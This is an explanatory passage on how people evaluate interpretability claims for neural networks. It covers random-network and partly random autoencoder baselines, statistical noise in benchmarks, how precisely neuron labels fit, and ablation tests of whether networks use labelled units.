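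For language models, the most direct comparison is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised copies of them. In one kind of copy, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each group of weights. In another, they randomised everything except the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token (a word or piece of a word). They also trained autoencoders on the models with their original weights from before training.

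The control was the trained model with a new random embedding for each token every time the token occurred. The model's activations therefore had no consistent connection with the text, so nobody should be able to describe its features.

A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used only a feature's description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage were ones on which that feature was active. The automatic interpretability score is the probability that the model rates a correct highlighting above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

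In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The score can therefore distinguish features that follow the text from features that don't, but it isn't a reliable sign that the network had to learn a feature. In smaller models, however, such as the one with 70 million weights, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained version.

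A random network can have features that are easy to describe because, even with random weights, it treats the same token in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can learn a feature that is active only on the word "river", and the description "the word river" will predict its activity almost perfectly. Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why such structure is easy to extract. Language may already consist of many rare elements, which a random network preserves, or the random network may itself make the activations sparser. Their small-scale experiments give some support to both.

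Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more abstract features, and looked for a sign of this in how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. They measured the spread with entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models. In the randomised models it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth.

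High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the control also had high entropy in every layer. Its features were active on many tokens for no describable reason. A feature is more promising if it is active on many different tokens and can also be described accurately, such as one for legal text. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, but it can already help a reader judge a count. A thousand well-described features are better evidence of learning if most of them are active on many different words than if most are active on only one.

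An untrained baseline should have the same full architecture as the trained model, because architecture alone can make units look selective. For example, mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, and this routing can make units look selective even without training.

### Autoencoders with random parts

An autoencoder may learn very little even when the network it describes has learned a great deal. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the trained network and randomising parts of the autoencoder.

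A sparse autoencoder approximates a list of activations *x* as a sum of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

The encoder computes from *x* how active each feature is (the *z* values). The decoder holds a direction *d* for each feature, and *b* is a constant. If an autoencoder finds the network's real features, it must have learned suitable directions and suitable times for each feature to be active. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines that prevent or restrict this learning:

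- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change. Its encoder trains normally.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts with random directions, and they can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.)
- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights, which largely determine in advance which inputs activate each feature. It learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

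The autoencoders, each with 73,728 features, were trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. To test interpretability, a language model described 200 features and used each description to predict which of 100 passages activate the feature. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the best baseline and 90% for the fully trained autoencoder, compared with 50% for guessing.

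Two other tests ask more of the features. In sparse probing, the researchers pick the one feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, and measure how accurately it classifies new texts. In causal editing, they replace some of the feature values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves it saying that people in Paris speak French. These are the results for one common autoencoder design, along with the share of the variation in the activations that each version reproduces:

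| Autoencoder | Variation reproduced | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues compare the best baseline on each test with the trained autoencoder, and report scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline matched the autoencoder on every test, and the Frozen Decoder was much worse at editing. Still, any one of these scores alone would be weak evidence that the autoencoder had found real features. Korznikov and colleagues note that with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

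The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because its restriction leaves room for a good deal of learning. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder's directions have practically no chance of coming close to any particular real feature. This is true if close means 0.8, but a similarity of 0.6 might be enough to do well on the tests.

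They partly answered this objection in a follow-up that raised the required similarity to 0.95, which lowers the best possible similarity with such a feature to about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Most of each score evidently doesn't depend on learning accurate directions, though the encoder could still learn throughout.

About 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features had interpretability scores above 0.7, even though random weights largely determined when they were active. This is the most useful baseline for judging a count. In a similar set-up, the share of features scoring above 0.7 would have to be more than about 30% to exceed it.

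Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct total number of features and the correct number active at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

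TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so the task was possible, but the other three recovered almost none. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well with the wrong features. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently of one another, so the 7–9% is not an estimate of how many features autoencoders miss in language models.

### The count as a statistical estimate

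Both sides of these comparisons vary between runs, so a reader also needs to know how large a difference must be to be meaningful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The spread of the results implies that scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.016 on the interpretability test, and by about 0.035 on sparse probing with one feature, for the difference to be reliable.

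If the noise is similar in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the 0.03 gap in interpretability is probably real, though small. A change of seed could produce the 0.03 gap in probing in a single run.

Two of the tests measure how precisely researchers can remove a concept by switching off features. At some settings, their scores fell as the autoencoder trained for longer, which would make an untrained autoencoder look better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four similar autoencoder designs from three random starts each, and the designs differed by more than chance on only seven of 34 measures. The most reliable of the tests that go beyond reconstruction was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five.

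This makes the results from random baselines harder to interpret. When a trained autoencoder and a partly random one get similar scores, the trained one may have learned little, or the test may be too crude to detect what it learned. In either case, a high score is poor evidence that the autoencoder found real features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a general proposal from problems of this kind. It treats every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, which researchers infer from a limited number of observations and which could have come out differently. They should state what they are estimating, give its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. For a count, this could mean running the same procedure on *B* randomised networks and calculating

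p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a trained layer has 60 unique detectors and none of 20 randomised networks reaches 60. Then p = 1/21, or about 0.048, so a count this high would be unusual for a randomised network. If two of the 20 reached 60, p would be 3/21, or about 0.14, and the count would be weak evidence of learning. The p-value doesn't show how much the trained and randomised counts differ, so a paper should also report the randomised networks' counts.

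The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In one of the paper's experiments, a simple classifier sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable using the activations of the language model BERT. It did much better than guessing at every layer. But classifiers that used 100 randomised copies of BERT also did better than guessing, and the test could not distinguish any layer of the trained model from these copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so guessing is the wrong baseline for finding out what the model itself has computed.

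An explanation can beat a good baseline without being the only one that fits. The paper illustrates this with a system in which parts A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. Switching off either part shows that the other is sufficient. Someone who ran only one of these tests could report a correct result but a misleading explanation. To discover that both parts matter, they would have to turn each part on separately while the input is off.

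Proper baselines needn't take much work. Researchers can rotate a layer's activations or shuffle the labels without retraining the network, and they can often reuse activations they have already recorded. The paper also exempts exploratory work, so a researcher who uses a list of labelled units only to find something worth testing doesn't have to show first that the list beats chance.

### What can be said for sparse autoencoders

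The simplest defence is that trained autoencoders do beat the random ones. Across the layers and models that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained version was significantly better at reproducing activations in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. They describe their paper as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. Heap and colleagues also say their results don't imply that autoencoders fail to find meaningful features in trained models.

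Another defence is that features may work in groups, so testing them singly underestimates what the autoencoder has learned. There is some evidence for this. With the five best features instead of one, the trained autoencoder in the table above reached 0.85 in probing and its best baseline 0.80, a wider gap than with a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time. If only the groups are meaningful, then labels on individual features and counts of them are not. This reply is convincing about counts, though groups of features could still be useful for some other purpose.

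Earlier studies also found clearer differences. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues' result that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer language model from a random one. They also cite work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs from text because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way particular words are. On this account, random baselines score well on inputs such as text, which already contain many simple elements that are easy to name.

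Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that a random network also computes something, and that the autoencoder describes it correctly. If so, the autoencoder may still be a sound instrument, but the count is less informative, because a feature for a single word may correctly describe almost any network that reads text.

Taken together, these replies make it likely that trained autoencoders learn something the random ones lack. They don't rescue a high score that comes without a baseline. For that, a researcher has to choose the baseline that matches the claim:

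| Baseline | What a clearly higher real count can exclude |
|---|---|
| Random rotation of the same layer | Any set of directions in the layer would match as many concepts |
| Untrained or randomised network | The matches come from the inputs, the architecture or the labelling method, without any training |
| New random embedding for every token | The labelling method finds patterns even in activations unrelated to the text |
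| Autoencoder with random directions or a random encoder | A large dictionary would do as well without learning that part |
| Shuffled concept labels | The units match the concepts only by coincidence |

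## Checking that each label fits its unit

A count can be far above its baseline even though many of its labels are wrong. The label "lamp" fails when the unit is active without a lamp (a false alarm) or inactive when a lamp is present (a miss). The hypothetical lamp detector that narrowly passed Network Dissection's threshold made both errors often. Of its strongest responses, 80% fell on other things, and it missed 95% of the lamp area.

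Many labels come from looking only at the inputs that activate a unit most, which hides both errors. Suppose the 20 images that activate a unit most strongly all show lamps. Because the researcher selected these images by activation, they can't include a lamp that leaves the unit inactive. They also can't include any of the ten thousand umbrella pictures that activate the unit slightly less than these lamps do.

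### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures of selectivity to the same units to see whether the measures agreed. They recorded the activations of 5,210 units in three late layers of AlexNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN) trained on ImageNet, in response to the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly.

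One measure, precision, takes the 60 images that activate a unit most and finds the largest share that belong to one class. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues had called a unit an object detector if this share was above 75%. Another measure, class selectivity, compares the unit's average activation on one class, μ_A, with its average on everything else, μ_B:

(μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B)

One unit scored very well as a detector of Monarch butterflies, even though 72 photographs of Monarchs did not activate it at all. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, which gave it a precision of 0.98, and its class selectivity was 0.92. Those 59 were fewer than 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the collection, and the activations for the rest were spread over the unit's whole range.

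A lower threshold catches more Monarchs but also more other images. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used informedness, which is the share of Monarch images above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The butterfly unit scored 0.82, but more than 99% of the images above the threshold that gave this score did not show Monarchs.

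A unit can have high informedness and still produce many false alarms because only about one image in 580 shows a Monarch. For example, if 92% of the Monarchs and 10% of the other images are above the threshold, informedness is 0.82, but those images are about 1,140 Monarchs and 72,000 others. If half the images in the collection were Monarchs, about 90% of the images above the threshold would be Monarchs. The 99% figure therefore depends on the collection as well as the unit. It is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether an ImageNet photograph that activates the unit shows a Monarch.

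Class selectivity misleads for a similar reason. A score of 0.9 means the average activation is 19 times as high on the class as elsewhere. If a unit averages 19 on Monarchs and 1 on the other 720,000 images, it could have an activation of 50 on 14,400 of those other images and 0 on the rest. It would then respond strongly to more than ten times as many other images as there are Monarchs.

The choice of measure can greatly change a count. Of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues examined in one layer, 1,487 (66%) had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 (0.6%) had a precision above 0.9. They also showed people computer-generated images designed to activate each unit as strongly as possible. Only 4.3% of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer had images in which at least 80% of viewers saw a familiar object. For one of these units, viewers saw dogs and the photograph that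 activated it most showed a retriever, but the unit's average activation was highest for the class "monitor".

Gale and colleagues also examined the three units that Network Dissection had scored highest for "bus" in two versions of GoogLeNet and one of VGG-16. On average, pictures of buses activated these units more than other pictures did, but none of the units reached a precision of 0.75, and one had a precision of 0. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Network Dissection tests whether a unit responds to the part of a picture that contains a bus, whereas Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's single label for each whole picture. If a unit responded to a bus in the background of a picture labelled as something else, that would count as a false alarm.

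They conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they acknowledge that this depends partly on what counts as a detector. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, a unit should have more hits than either misses or false alarms. They think the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. A label for a wing pattern, for example, might fit it better than "Monarch butterfly".

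### One unit, three meanings

A label can also fit one collection of inputs but not another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated randomly chosen units in the final layer of the language model BERT. For unit 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

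To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators ten sentences at a time from four collections. The annotators didn't know whether the sentences were the ones that activated a unit most strongly or a random selection. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from single units, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the random selections. Over the four collections, units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

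The patterns were mostly real, since random selections of sentences seldom had one, but random directions had them just as often as the units did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so that the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a town may look alike because they stand on the same few streets, but you can't learn what "north" means from their style, and the northernmost houses in another town will look different.

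For 1.9% of unit-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the unit's activation rose. Chance would produce such a steady trend in a single collection only 1.7% of the time, and very rarely in all four. Units can therefore have a stable connection with words that people would not discover from the top ten sentences.

The units in the BERT experiment are entries in the final layer's output. The neurons in the 2026 studies are inside the layers, and each applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so there is more reason to expect a single neuron to be meaningful than a single output entry. The BERT result doesn't show that the neurons' labels would change too, but researchers can easily check by repeating the labelling on a different kind of text.

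### Testing written descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested for both errors in 300 of the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had published for neurons in GPT-2 XL. All 300 were in the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own score.

To find misses, they had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. To find false alarms, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the description. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test inputs that fit its description, and only half of the inputs that activated it fit the description. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.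 A neuron for colour words was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

The descriptions did contain information. Huang and colleagues combined the two percentages into a single score from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.56 for the real descriptions and 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. But GPT-4's score did not show which of the 300 descriptions were better, since its correlation with the new score was −0.1. The test was also strict. It counted any activation above zero as firing, so some of the false alarms may have been too weak to affect the model.

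GPT-4's scoring procedure could hardly have detected the misses. It used ten passages for each neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The five strong passages all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The error can appear only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a share *r* of all passages does, the probability of this is

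1 − (1 − r)⁵ ≈ 5r

If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the probability is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the label can get a perfect score despite being wrong about half of what it covers.

Some labels are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those that Bills and colleagues published contain the phrase "related to". One is "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai", and it isn't clear whether the neuron should be active on Paris. A researcher who counts Paris as a success if the neuron is active, and ignores it otherwise, will never find the label wrong.

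Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the described neurons to represent the concepts in their descriptions. They chose tasks that the model solves reliably, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They ran the model on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, copied a neuron's activation from that run into the original run, and checked the answer. If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

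No single neuron changed an answer in this way, so the researchers tried groups. They ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched a concept, such as verbs or locations, and replaced the top-ranked ones together. On most tasks, this had about the same effect as replacing the same number of random neurons. Only the groups chosen for numbers had a larger effect. Groups of neurons whose activations followed the concept in the test sentences had a much larger effect. In the first layer, replacing the 20% of neurons that followed it best had 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. The model had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the published descriptions mostly didn't help find them.

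### Newer descriptions and an easy comparison

The descriptions that AI agents wrote for Tigges and colleagues do well on several tests. In the detection test, a judge model uses only the description to predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage. The judge is right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text.

Random text makes this a fairly easy test. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "Colorado". Few random passages mention any American state, so the descriptions "Colorado", "American states" and "places in the western United States" would all separate the passages that activate the neuron from the random ones well. Only passages about Utah or Denver would reveal which description is right. Huang and colleagues found this weakness in GPT-4's scoring, where the random passages almost never contained the case that would expose the error.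 When Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar task on a different model, descriptions of features from a partly random autoencoder were also right 87% of the time.

In ordinary use, a judge with 95% accuracy could also be wrong about most of the passages it picks out. Suppose that a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000 and that the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage. In a million passages, it would correctly pick out 950 of the 1,000 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick out 49,950 others, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right.

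testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply published four days after the study, makes a broader objection. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate surprising behaviour, so descriptions should also work on surprising inputs. The post suggests testing them on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, strings of nonsense, system prompts, and prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes a simple minimum standard: an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn by reading the prompt.

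The simulation test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues remove a neuron's contribution and measure how much the model's performance drops. They then use the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each word, and replace the missing values with the estimates. This repairs 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if removing the neuron does 10 units of damage and at most 8 can be repaired, the estimates repair about 5.8.

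This result is better evidence than the 95% because it weights each error by how much it affects the model, so missing an important word counts for more than a false alarm that changes nothing. But the test covers only high activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this by showing that removing the weakest activations does only modest harm to the model. The descriptions may still be wrong about weaker responses.

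The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. This shows that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, but it doesn't rule out other causes. A neuron that responds very strongly to invented sentences about Colorado might also respond to something else.

Tigges and colleagues deal with several causes of a neuron's activity by sorting that activity into modes. A mode depends on the neuron's role in the model, not on the subject of the text, so passages about different subjects can share a mode. This may partly explain why most of their neurons have one dominant mode, while *NeuronScope*, which sorts by meaning, found several clusters per neuron. Some neurons have several modes, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues describe some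 as "genuinely polysemantic".

A single label is especially risky if a neuron's meaning depends on how strongly it activates. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that even the neurons most relevant to a concept consistently responded to other concepts. Different concepts tended to produce different ranges of activation, with little overlap. If a neuron's activation is usually around 8 for one concept and around 4 for another, a researcher who looks only at values above 7 will find a consistent label and miss the second concept.

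### When the human concept is the wrong one

A unit that seems to respond to unrelated things may have a simpler description that nobody has thought of. Cammarata believes that researchers missed such descriptions for the best-known polysemantic units. The most famous is the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1, which researchers usually explained by superposition.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a related example that introduced many researchers to the idea of superposition. A car unit in InceptionV1 fed into several dog units in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog units, from which later units could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later unit uses that combination, so the network wasn't storing anything there. He knows of no other published example of the same kind.

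Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalization, in which a neuron expands step by step, as one did from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". Each step is reasonable, but someone who sees only the first and last will think the neuron combines them arbitrarily. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 and followed its least understandable neurons through training, he found them expanding to respond to things close to what they already detected.

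This explanation is risky because enough intermediate steps can connect almost any two things. It becomes testable if the steps have to appear in order during training. If the neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy", the explanation would be wrong. Network size provides another test. If networks combine unrelated things when they have too few neurons to represent them separately, smaller networks should have more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

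Even if recursive generalization is right, it doesn't make the original label accurate. A neuron's history may explain why both "iy" and "do it yourself" activate it, but someone with only the label "iy" will still be surprised when it fires on "do it yourself". The label has to include the offshoots, or at least let a reader predict them. A neuron pole can be among the estimated 90% that have one main job and still have offshoots that its label leaves out.

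### What a neuron adds to the output

All of these tests compare a label with the inputs that activate a unit. A label can also describe what the unit does next, and the two descriptions may have little in common. A neuron in a language model adds its activation *a* multiplied by a fixed list of numbers *w* to a running total that later layers read, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain:

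contribution = a × w

Many different inputs may determine *a*, which sets the size and sign of the neuron's contribution. Because *w* is the same every time, that contribution always lies along the same line.

To find out what *w* means, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A lens in this sense converts a model's internal numbers into something people can read, usually a set of likely words. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number in a later result would change if each number in an earlier one changed slightly. It differs from one context to the next, so the J-lens uses the average over a large number of positions in text:

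J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

We can apply this average to *w* to estimate which words the neuron makes more likely. For example, if a small push along *w* raises the score of "John" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another, the average effect is 2.

An average can be wrong for a particular context, and a few bad measurements can distort it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions give very noisy values that corrupt the J-lens. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. Shone and Dunlap also test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

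The clearest example is the neuron that adds "John" in answers about both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron works through negative activations, so it contributes the reverse of its output vector *w*, and someone who looked only at its positive activations would miss what it does.

Shone and Dunlap seldom found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once (about 1% of cases or less). This weakens one of the main arguments against studying neurons, because a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still make a single, readable contribution each time. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, so researchers may not need a new way of reading it for each layer.

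But a clear output can be a poor label for some purposes. "John" describes precisely what the neuron adds, but it doesn't show whether the model is dealing with passwords or the Bible. Someone who wanted to detect conversations about hacking would need to know what activates the neuron. The J-lens may also be less useful for neurons whose effect has no convenient word, such as keeping track of where a quotation ends, because it expresses contributions in words.

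Shone and Dunlap also studied how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons before it got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so someone could still read it from the group. The model's reliance on many neurons may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that changed an answer, since other neurons could have supplied the same information. It doesn't explain why whole groups chosen by their descriptions did little better than random ones.

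## Testing whether the network uses the units

A label can fit a unit on every input tested even if the rest of the network doesn't use that unit. Network Dissection can't detect this because it compares the unit's activations with concept labels on a set of images, without running any of the layers that come after the unit.

Suppose that 90 of a layer's 256 units are detectors, and we edit g so that it multiplies their activations by zero. The edited network would probably classify photographs badly, but the layer would still have 90 detectors for the same concepts. This would be true even if g labeled every photograph "bedroom". The edit changes the network's answers but not the count, which is the reverse of what happened in the rotation experiment.

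Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes one number, *x*, and computes three units and an output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Units h₁ and h₃ have the same activation on every input, so a method based only on activations must give them the same label and score, even though only h₃ affects the output. This objection applies both when people rate a unit's images and when researchers score written descriptions by how well the descriptions predict activations.

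It is unlikely that most detectors are unused, because training adjusts f and g together, and a unit with no influence on the output gets no corrections that would turn it into a lamp detector. But a unit may have become a detector because it helped early in training and then lost its influence, or the network may use it for something that merely tends to accompany lamps. Researchers have to experiment on the network to find out whether either is the case.

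### Removing one unit at a time

To test whether a network uses a unit, researchers can ablate it, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measure how much worse the network performs. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated units to test whether those with high class selectivity matter more than the rest. They tested a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet.

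In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers and was absent in later ones. Depth may also have contributed to the correlation across all layers, because units in deeper layers are more selective and removing them does less damage. Morcos and colleagues warned that explaining networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

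Morcos and colleagues found that class-selective units do not matter more than other units to a network's overall performance. This is limited evidence about Network Dissection, because a unit can match a concept well and still have low class selectivity. A good wheel detector, for example, is active on cars, buses and bicycles. Morcos and colleagues state that they did not examine selectivity for features of this kind.

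Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance hides the damage done by removing a unit. Three of the four researchers had helped to create Network Dissection. They took an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Each class makes up 1/365 of the overall figure, so these two losses together lower it by 38/365, or about 0.1 points.

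For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, on waterfalls, after a waterfall unit was removed. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates these drops somewhat, because with 200 test images per class, some class will lose a few points by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random mixtures of units, which lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing single units did. They confirmed that selective units matter little to overall accuracy, so their finding that single units matter to particular classes is compatible with the first study.

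How well a unit matched a concept only moderately predicted this damage. Removing a unit with a higher IoU tended to reduce accuracy more on the class it affected most, but class selectivity predicted the size of the loss better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a unit matching a concept spreads its contribution over many classes.

Concept match was marginally better than class selectivity at predicting which class would be harmed most. A simple classifier trained on units from three networks predicted correctly for 38.67% of the units in two others with concept match and 38.08% with class selectivity, a difference of three units out of 512. Both results are far better than picking one of 365 classes at random, but the predictions were wrong for about three units in five. The classifier had each unit's IoU with all 1,198 concepts, which is much more information than a single label such as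 "bed".

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined how few units a class depends on. They tested whether a VGG-16 network, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer, could tell ski resorts from other places, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images, then removed the top-ranked units together and tested the network on new images.

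Removing the top four units, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut the network's accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, a loss of more than half its margin over guessing. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5% but lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When Bau and colleagues kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, but accuracy over all classes was 2.1%. A few units can therefore be nearly enough for one narrow task but almost useless for the others.

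In the ski-resort experiment, Bau and colleagues started with the important units and found that they had sensible labels. Someone with a count of detectors needs to know the converse, whether units with good labels are important. Bau and colleagues also offer some evidence on this, having found that units among the four most important for many classes matched concepts better than units that were important to one class or none.

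Their experiments on an image generator are more direct because they chose those units by label. In a network that generates pictures of churches, they removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky. The units had the effects their labels suggested, but a generator's units act before the object exists, so the same may not be true of a classifier's tree units.

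### Training networks to have less selective units

Removing a unit tests a network that learned its task with that unit in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

When α is negative, training penalises selectivity. In a ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. A selectivity of 0.35 means that a unit responds about 2.1 times as strongly to one class as to the others on average, and 0.22 means about 1.6 times. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and fell below it only when selectivity was reduced further. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, training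 could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two points. Rewarding selectivity made the networks less accurate.

Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations of units, because training might merely have moved the selectivity from single units into combinations, as a rotation would. The combinations they found had become less selective too, although hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers.

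The networks evidently don't need highly class-selective units to perform well, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. If it learned to rely on them during training, removing them would hurt its performance. A network with few class-selective units could also have many units that detect concepts shared by several classes, such as windows.

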